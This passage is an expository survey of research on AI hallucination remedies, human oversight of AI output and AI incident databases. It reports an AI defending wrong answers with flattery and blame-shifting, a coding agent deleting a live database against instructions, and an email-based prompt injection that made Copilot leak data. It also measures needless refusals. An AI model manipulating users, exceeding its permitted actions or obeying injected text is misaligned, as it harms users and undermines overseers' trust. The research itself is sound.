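By 2024, companies were selling such systems to lawyers, and one advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these products on more than 200 preregistered legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it included a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete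 answers to 62%.

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Many errors were misreadings of real cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held, and reported that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a federal question, which is legally impossible. Searching by similarity can also bring up law that no longer applies. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion with a standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

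Those products are now old, but a newer test showed a similar pattern. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Models had to cite a source for each factual claim and then answer two follow-up questions. An automated judge fetched the cited sources, read them in full where it could, and checked whether they supported the claims. The rates below are shares of claims checked, except in programming, where they are shares of whole responses.

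| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate but did not help it with programming, nor did it help GPT-5.2 with legal cases. It reduced invented references much more than unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share whose content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason is that the models could not open PDF files from their search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. An unsupported claim that cites a real paper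 is harder to spot than an invented title, because a reader who looks up the paper will find it.

The exact rates are uncertain. Two graduate students also checked about 120 of the claims, and the judge agreed with them 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

Search helps only if the system uses it. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news from after their training and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini searched on more than 90% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. With search, it answered 83% of the news questions correctly, up from 37% without it. Its wrong answers fell from about 14% to 3% (calculated from the published figures),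 and it declined to answer the remaining questions.

Mistral Small searched on only a fifth of the news questions, and its accuracy barely rose, from 39% to 42%. When it did search, it answered 38 of 39 questions correctly. It abstained on 90 others without searching, so many of those refusals were probably unnecessary. Its results are not quite comparable with GPT-5 mini's, because the researchers told Mistral Small to search only for current or obscure facts, and a bug in their code kept GPT-5 mini from receiving that instruction. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, the other model that searched selectively, did worse on news questions without a time cue such as "recent" or a year.

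The benefit and cost of search vary between models. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the shipping rules for hazardous cargo. Search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 32.2% to 81.9% on questions that required looking up an entry in the official list. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it added 5.6 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 538. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) similarly found that search helped weaker models detect and correct hallucinations more than it helped stronger ones. A company using a model that already performs well on a subject may therefore pay a lot for a small gain.

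### Comparing several answers

A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time. Asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such arbitrary errors confabulations. Their method measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning:

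1. The system asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second model compares the answers and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. Software calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread among them.

In the simplest version, if group c contains n_c of the M answers, the formula is:

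semantic entropy = −Σ (n_c / M) × ln(n_c / M)

Suppose that ten answers about sotorasib fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Answers | Share, p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy is 0.90. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. Grouping by meaning matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. A measure that compared only wording could give the maximum score to ten correct answers phrased in ten ways. The operator chooses a cut-off, above which the system can warn the user, run a search or decline to answer.

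Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions and six models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored 79.0%. The best of three alternatives, which asked the model to judge whether its own answer was true, scored 69.8%. Semantic entropy also beat simpler checks on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, after software had turned each claim into questions.

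The main drawback is computing time. The system generates ten extra answers and may need up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another, if all ten differ and it compares every pair in both directions. The two-answer consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested works on the same principle and takes less computing time.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024). If the training data contain a common misconception, all ten answers may state it, and the entropy is then zero, as it is for a well-known fact. Its grouping of answers can also be too strict. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method flagged a confabulation, although the answers were compatible.

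Semantic entropy also works poorly for some related tasks. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested whether it could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It averaged about 53% across ten models, close to chance. One likely reason is that a model that replies "I don't know" ten times is as consistent as one that gives the right answer ten times.

### Training a model to abstain

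Instead of checking every answer after the fact, developers can train a model to decline when it is unsure. The usual method needs a large set of questions with known answers, so that the developer can reward the model for abstaining where it would have been wrong. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tried to do without the known answers. They measured a model's confidence by the average log-probability of the m tokens in its answer:

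confidence = (1/m) × Σ ln P(token i | question, earlier tokens)

The researchers ranked the training questions by this score. They trained the model to say "I'm not sure" to the lowest-scoring questions and to repeat its own answer to the others. They then tested six models on 700 factual questions about people and things that did not appear in the training questions. The error rates in the table are shares of the questions answered. The last column is a calculation that assumes the untrained models answered almost every question.

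| Model | Error rate before | Error rate after | Questions answered after | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 38.5% | 19% | about 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 17.1% | 28% | about 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 16.4% | 38% | about 43% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 28.6% | 8% | about 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 18.5% | 9% | about 78% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 17.9% | 19% | about 63% |

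The method did about as well as training with known answers, which reduced the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B to 14.9%. But even the best models lost more than two-fifths of their right answers, and Qwen3 4B ended up answering fewer than one question in ten. Giving the uncertain questions extra weight in training, without teaching the model to abstain, did not help.

Asaria and colleagues also report about seven useful abstentions for each one that blocked a right answer. That ratio does not match the table, where Llama 3.1 8B blocked roughly five right answers for every eight wrong ones. It presumably comes from a more lenient setting, because they also report that 39% of all items still received wrong answers. Most of those, 36% of all items, were errors the model had made with high confidence, and the training reinforced them by teaching the model to repeat its own answers. Consistent errors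 limit semantic entropy in a similar way.

Fan and colleagues found that models have more difficulty abstaining when they have partial knowledge. In a separate test of 350 short questions, models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. The researchers suggest this is because a model has usually seen some trace of a real work, so a guess has some chance of being right.

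A different kind of training targets questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, used school mathematics problems with one number removed, along with other unanswerable questions. Reasoning models often noticed the gap within the first quarter of their written reasoning, then carried on and guessed. The researchers rewarded them for stopping sooner:

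reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the final response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the first sentence that identifies the missing information. Abstaining counts as correct when the problem is unanswerable. Suppose sentence 10 is the first to identify the missing information. A model that abstains after 40 sentences scores 0.625, and one that abstains after 12 scores about 0.92. A model that guesses after 40 sentences scores only 0.125.

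The researchers trained three models of about 4 billion weights and one of 8 billion. On average, the share of unanswerable questions the models declined to answer rose by 17.5 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. Their reasoning was 44% shorter. A simple penalty for length lowered accuracy by 9 points. A reward for correctness alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so the clearest benefit of the new reward is the shorter reasoning. Training requires a second model to judge each sentence, and the trained models still answered some questions they should have declined.

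The loss of right answers is far smaller here than in the experiment by Asaria and colleagues, but the task is also easier in one respect. A model can notice that a number is missing by reading the problem carefully, but rereading a question about an obscure birthday won't show that it has misremembered the date.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that reasoning models abstained less reliably than ordinary versions from the same families, which they attribute to the reasoning training. However, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources on this question and found no controlled comparison in which one specific change both improved reasoning and made factual claims less reliable.

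### How a model decides whether to answer

In an interpretability study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal calculations that lead to the output of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found that the model declined by default when asked about unfamiliar things. When it recognised a name, internal signals called "known entity" features suppressed that default and allowed an answer. The model can hallucinate when it recognises a name but doesn't have the fact in question.

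The researchers tested this by changing the signals directly. The model declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up. When they artificially added the signals for familiarity, it began to hallucinate, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. *Do I Know This Entity?* found similar signals in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, and changing them also affected whether it answered. These experiments show that the signals influence whether a model answers, but not how many everyday hallucinations they account for.

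Nguyen and colleagues looked for the mechanism in ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights. They looked at the model's scores for possible first tokens, took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin a refusal, such as "I don't know":

margin = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

The margin is the log-probability of the model's most likely answering token minus that of its most likely abstaining token. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and a negative margin predicts that it will abstain. This prediction matched the full response 97.6% of the time. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, which means the answering token was about 26 times as probable as the abstaining token (e^3.25).

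To find which parts of the network produce the margin, the researchers attached an adjustable valve to each part. They set the valves to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open all the valves and, separately, to close them. The valves that resisted this pressure marked the parts that mattered, typically about 5% of the total. The parts that promoted answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

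Disabling the abstaining parts made the models answer more often, as expected. Surprisingly, disabling the answering parts did too, and it also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The answering parts therefore carry information about whether a question has an answer, so developers can't stop a model guessing simply by removing them.

### Errors against refusals

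Nguyen and colleagues also strengthened each group of parts and measured both kinds of mistake. Separately, they trained a small network to use the signals from these parts to determine whether the model should answer. The error figure in the last row is calculated from the network's overall accuracy, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
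|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Strengthen the abstaining parts | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Strengthen the answering parts | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Let the small network decide | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

Strengthening the abstaining parts removed about ten errors per hundred unanswerable questions but added almost ten needless refusals per hundred answerable ones. Any system that just becomes more cautious faces this trade-off. The small network did better on both measures because it told the two kinds of question apart more accurately. However, most of its benefit came from fewer needless refusals, and it still let the model answer about a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

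The network's decisions were right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own margin. An equally small network that read randomly chosen parts was also right 69% of the time, which suggests that the researchers had found the right parts. A rival detector that read much more of the model's internal activity reached 79%. All these figures concern questions that have no answer or lack the information needed for one, so they do not show that the network would catch a wrong date for a real event.

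Yu and colleagues distinguish detecting a possible error from deciding whether to answer, verify, revise or abstain, so better detection alone doesn't settle what the system should do next. If the system can search, it need not refuse when an answer is doubtful. Mistral Small gave 38 right answers in 39 searches, and it would have lost those answers by refusing instead. None of these experiments measured how well all four remedies work together.

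The results for training models to abstain come only from small models, with 8 billion weights or fewer. The main circuit results come from models with up to 14 billion weights, although the small network also improved decisions by about 6 percentage points in two models with 27 billion and 35 billion weights. Larger models may have more reliable confidence signals, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Asaria and colleagues, the signal improved with size among the Llama models but was weakest in the largest Qwen3 model.

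| Remedy | Best controlled result | Cost | Failure that remains | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% | Longer inputs; 538 times the price in one test | Real sources that do not support the claim | Leading commercial models of early 2026 |
| Semantic entropy | Ranked right answers above wrong ones 79.0% of the time, against 69.8% for the best alternative | Ten extra answers per question, plus comparisons | Errors repeated every time | 7 to 70 billion weights; GPT-4 for biographies |
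| Training on the model's own confidence | Llama 3.1 8B's error rate among answers fell from 44.5% to 16.4% | About 43% of right answers | Confident errors | 1 to 8 billion weights only |
| Rewarding shorter reasoning | Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 points | 3 points of accuracy; a judging model during training | Some guesses when information is missing | About 4 to 8 billion weights only |
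| Reading the answer-or-abstain circuit | Correct decisions rose from 69% to 81% | Access to the model's internals; labelled questions | Wrong answers to answerable questions | 3 to 14 billion weights, with checks up to 35 billion |

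## Experiments on human oversight

None of the technical remedies removes every error, so many organisations rely on a person to catch the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall results. A doctor approving a suggested diagnosis, for example, has to judge one case, while the safety driver in the Tempe crash had to stay alert in a car that mostly drove itself. A manager who reviews last month's payments has time to think, but may find an error only after the money has been sent.

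Experimenters have concentrated on systems in which a person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, and more than 95% of the systems in them worked this way.

### Approving each output

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should make them doubt it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Errors of commission are easier to study, since researchers can plant wrong advice and see who follows it.

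In a 2023 study summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
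|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, so the study shows how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from a machine, not how they work with a real product.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.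 Everyone could also use conventional reference sources. Looking at ChatGPT's advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed-advice group received erroneous advice in only half of its cases, so the drop in those cases was probably larger than the average drop.

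The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

Expertise gives some protection against bad AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 laypeople, medical students and doctors used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. When the tool explained its answer in fluent prose, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if the answer was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. Experienced primary care doctors were not swayed by bad advice, while medical students deferred to it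 more often.

The laypeople's results show why average accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. If both figures are percentage points, the tool raises average accuracy whenever it is right more than about 62% of the time (21 / (13 + 21)). A tool that is right 90% of the time would raise the average by 9.6 points:

0.9 × 13 − 0.1 × 21 = 9.6

Those users would look like better diagnosticians, although they would be catching fewer of the tool's errors than if they had ignored it.

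Other groups follow wrong advice much less often. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. That experiment measured only errors of commission. The rate of automation bias varies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it seems to depend on the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable.

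### Challenging the model's answer

Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group asked GPT-4 to justify answers they doubted. The consultants were using the model to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check the model's output. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the study's size as 244 consultants, presumably including those who never challenged the model.

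GPT-4 generally defended its original recommendation, even when it was wrong. After a first challenge, its replies added statistics and other supporting material. If the consultant persisted, they included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, without changing the conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and then shifted the blame to the consultant, writing "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

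The study describes what the model wrote but does not measure how many consultants made a mistake because of it. GPT-4 is also several generations old. In the experiments by Dutta and colleagues, newer models often did the opposite and accepted a user's false statements about films and novels. A model's response to a challenge is therefore weak evidence of whether its answer was right, since it may defend a wrong answer or give up a right one. The consultant study recommends checking facts outside the chat and suggests using separate AI "judges" to criticise the output, though a judge will miss any error it shares with the model.

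### People and AI together compared with either alone

If a person approves an AI's decisions, the pair should ideally do better than the AI would by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this by combining the results of many experiments. They used Hedges' g, which puts different kinds of score on a common scale:

g ≈ (average score of group A − average score of group B) / standard deviation of the scores

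A g of 0.5 means that group A did better by half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using only experiments on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for this update.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
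| Results combined | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helps people, but on average the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. The update does not support the idea that this loss is fading, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2022–23 studies in the first review showed no overall loss. However, the update's estimate of the loss rests on only 171 results from 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

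Two experiments in the first review, which used the same interface, suggest why people working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

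This is a problem for oversight because organisations tend to adopt AI where it outperforms their staff. People may then reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but their reliance falls further below the best level.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Working with GPT-4o raised people's performance by 24 percentage points on average, and working with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 16. If people had just copied the AI's answers, the gap between the two gains should have been much larger. The paper attributes the gains to people's skill at getting useful information from the model, checking it for errors and relying on the model to the right degree.

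Most of these experiments measure how well people do a task, using outcomes such as accuracy, speed and creative quality. They provide less evidence about whether a person would stop a rare but disastrous action, and stopping such actions may be the main reason for having an overseer.

### Rare errors

In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were deliberately wrong, and in the Pakistan trial, half of one group's cases contained planted errors. A reviewer of a good AI system will see errors far less often. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, suggests that errors are harder to catch when they are rare.

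In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

The effect also occurs among professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 images in a test where cancers were common. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the later test.

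People miss extremely rare targets even more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a mobile game about airport security found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Of these experiments, *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* most closely resembles supervising a running system. Participants watched for two kinds of target at once. They missed the rarer kind more often and responded more slowly when they did see it.

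Suppose a reviewer checks 100,000 outputs from a model that gets 10% of them wrong, and later checks 100,000 from a better model that gets 1% wrong. With Wolfe's miss rates for those two frequencies, the results would be:

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 16% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 1,600 | 300 |
| Errors caught | 8,400 | 700 |
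| Outputs checked for each error caught | 12 | 143 |

The better model makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that get past the reviewer falls only by a factor of 5.3. The organisation is still safer than before, and would be even if the reviewer missed all 1,000 errors. The reviewer contributes less, however, because each error caught now takes 12 times as much checking. If the better model is so useful that the organisation runs it on more than about 533,000 outputs, more errors will get through than with the old one.

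These miss rates come from people looking at pictures, and the rates for people reading contracts or code could be quite different. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally easy to spot, but a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot because it no longer makes the obvious ones.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many of the misses disappear if they can correct their answers. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. An undo button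 should help if haste is the cause, but if mind wandering is, reviewers need more varied work or shorter shifts.

### Whether better design can make oversight work

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded from the evidence then available that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. Green also objected that a human check can make a flawed system seem acceptable, because the agency can point to the check instead of showing that the system works. He argued that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works.

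The trials support Green's first objection as a description of how people usually perform. The second objection is about how institutions behave, which laboratory experiments can't settle. Vaccaro and colleagues, using similar evidence, are more hopeful. They argue that poor average results don't make combining people and AI a bad idea, and that researchers should look for better ways to organise the work. Several designs have had some testing.

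In the skin-diagnosis study, people, even doctors, deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own opinion. *Trusting the Tool* likewise cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Deciding first takes little extra work for a diagnosis, but it is less practical when an AI agent has written 2,000 lines of code, because the reviewer would have to do the whole job first.

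**Showing uncertainty.** The 2024 review found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had more success with a warning based on other models. It gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the average verdict of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

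The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could be responsible for the result. Using planted errors may also have made the method look more effective than it is, because there is no particular reason to expect the three rating models to share a mistake that a researcher wrote, but they might well share one that ChatGPT made on its own.

**Explanations and warnings.** Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the 2026 update people gained more from AI that explained itself. The skin-diagnosis study suggests one possible reason for the difference. If explanations make people trust the AI more, they will help whenever the AI is usually right. Explanations can also help people catch errors. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. A link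 to the exact paragraph of a contract would make checking easier than a fluent argument would. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, plain warnings made non-experts less likely to pick up an AI's bias in a simulated medical task.

**Dividing the work.** In the 2026 update, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

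**Time and attention.** Giving people more time seems an obvious remedy for rare errors, but forcing them to wait before answering did not eliminate the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review this and other attempts, and add an experiment of their own:

| Change to the search task | Effect on the extra misses of rare targets |
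|---|---|
| A delay before people can answer | Did not eliminate them |
| Live feedback on areas not yet looked at | None |
| Showing half the items at a time | None |
| Filming the searcher | None, though detection improved overall |
| A second searcher | Studies disagree |
| A block of practice with common targets and feedback | Fewer misses |
| Known targets scattered through the work, with feedback | Fewer misses |

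Becker and colleagues tested the last two on 102 students, who searched for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. Both methods worked about equally well, and neither noticeably increased false alarms. In a second experiment, people looked for two different letters, and the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the one they needed to find. An organisation that plants fake errors in an AI's output would therefore mostly help its reviewers spot the kinds of error it had thought of. Planting may also be no better than simpler measures. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets did not lead to more detections than having two people screen every image.

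Planted errors can also measure how much a reviewer catches. Many countries require airports to project fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners learn immediately when they have found one, and in the United States those whose monthly detection rate falls below a set standard must retrain. An office that reviews AI output could plant errors in the same way and obtain the evidence that Green wanted agencies to produce.

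## What incident databases and field counts show

Researchers use collections of reported cases to learn what goes wrong outside experiments. The contents of each collection depend on who gathers the cases and what they count as one case.

### How the collections gather cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. By spring 2026 they had sent in 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors submit a news article they have read about an incident, though some run keyword searches. Human editors then check that the article describes a distinct event and group it with other reports of the same event. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident, according to Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.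 Nearly every entry gives the date, the system, the organisation that used it and the people it harmed. But the optional fields for technical cause and type of harm are often empty, so researchers who want to compare causes usually have to code the cases themselves.

The OECD's monitor relies mostly on software to collect and classify incidents. A news-analysis platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models label each cluster an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so if a newspaper returns to an accident a week later, the monitor may record a second incident. Trend stories and articles about possible weaknesses also get through the filter, so some entries don't describe actual events.

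*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection that covers AI agents and other systems that act with some autonomy. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source up to September 2026, including security advisories, court records, academic papers and the older incident databases. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record must have a retrievable source and a supporting quotation.

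The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. In July 2025 a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, which counts as real harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, which counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. One person assigned or settled the registry's labels and a second checked them all. The second person could see the first's choices, so the check does not measure how often two people would agree independently. The registry's researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

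### Why two counts from spring 2026 differ

Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. The OECD's total is more than six times as large counting only incidents, and about ten times as large with hazards included. The definitions don't explain the gap, because only the AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, which on its own would make its total larger.

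The OECD's monitor probably has more entries than the AI Incident Database mainly because its software takes in far more news than the database's volunteers do, and it also splits some events into several entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for the United States in 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed repeats and general stories. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, of which six described individual cases, three were safety tests and three were general reports. Deaths linked to chatbots attract unusually heavy coverage, so the proportion of repeats is probably lower for most other subjects.

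Both collections also miss many harms. For a harm to enter a database, someone must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, only one in 64 would enter the database. A fatal self-driving crash in the United States is much more likely to be included than harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Mengesha and colleagues use the second example to show how a real harm can go unidentified.

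### What the records show about causes

Children's incidents give one of the largest samples in which researchers coded the cause. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 reported cases in which AI harmed or could plausibly have harmed someone under 18. Most of the cases, 1,143, came from the OECD's monitor. The researchers gave each case one main cause:

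| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or another technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

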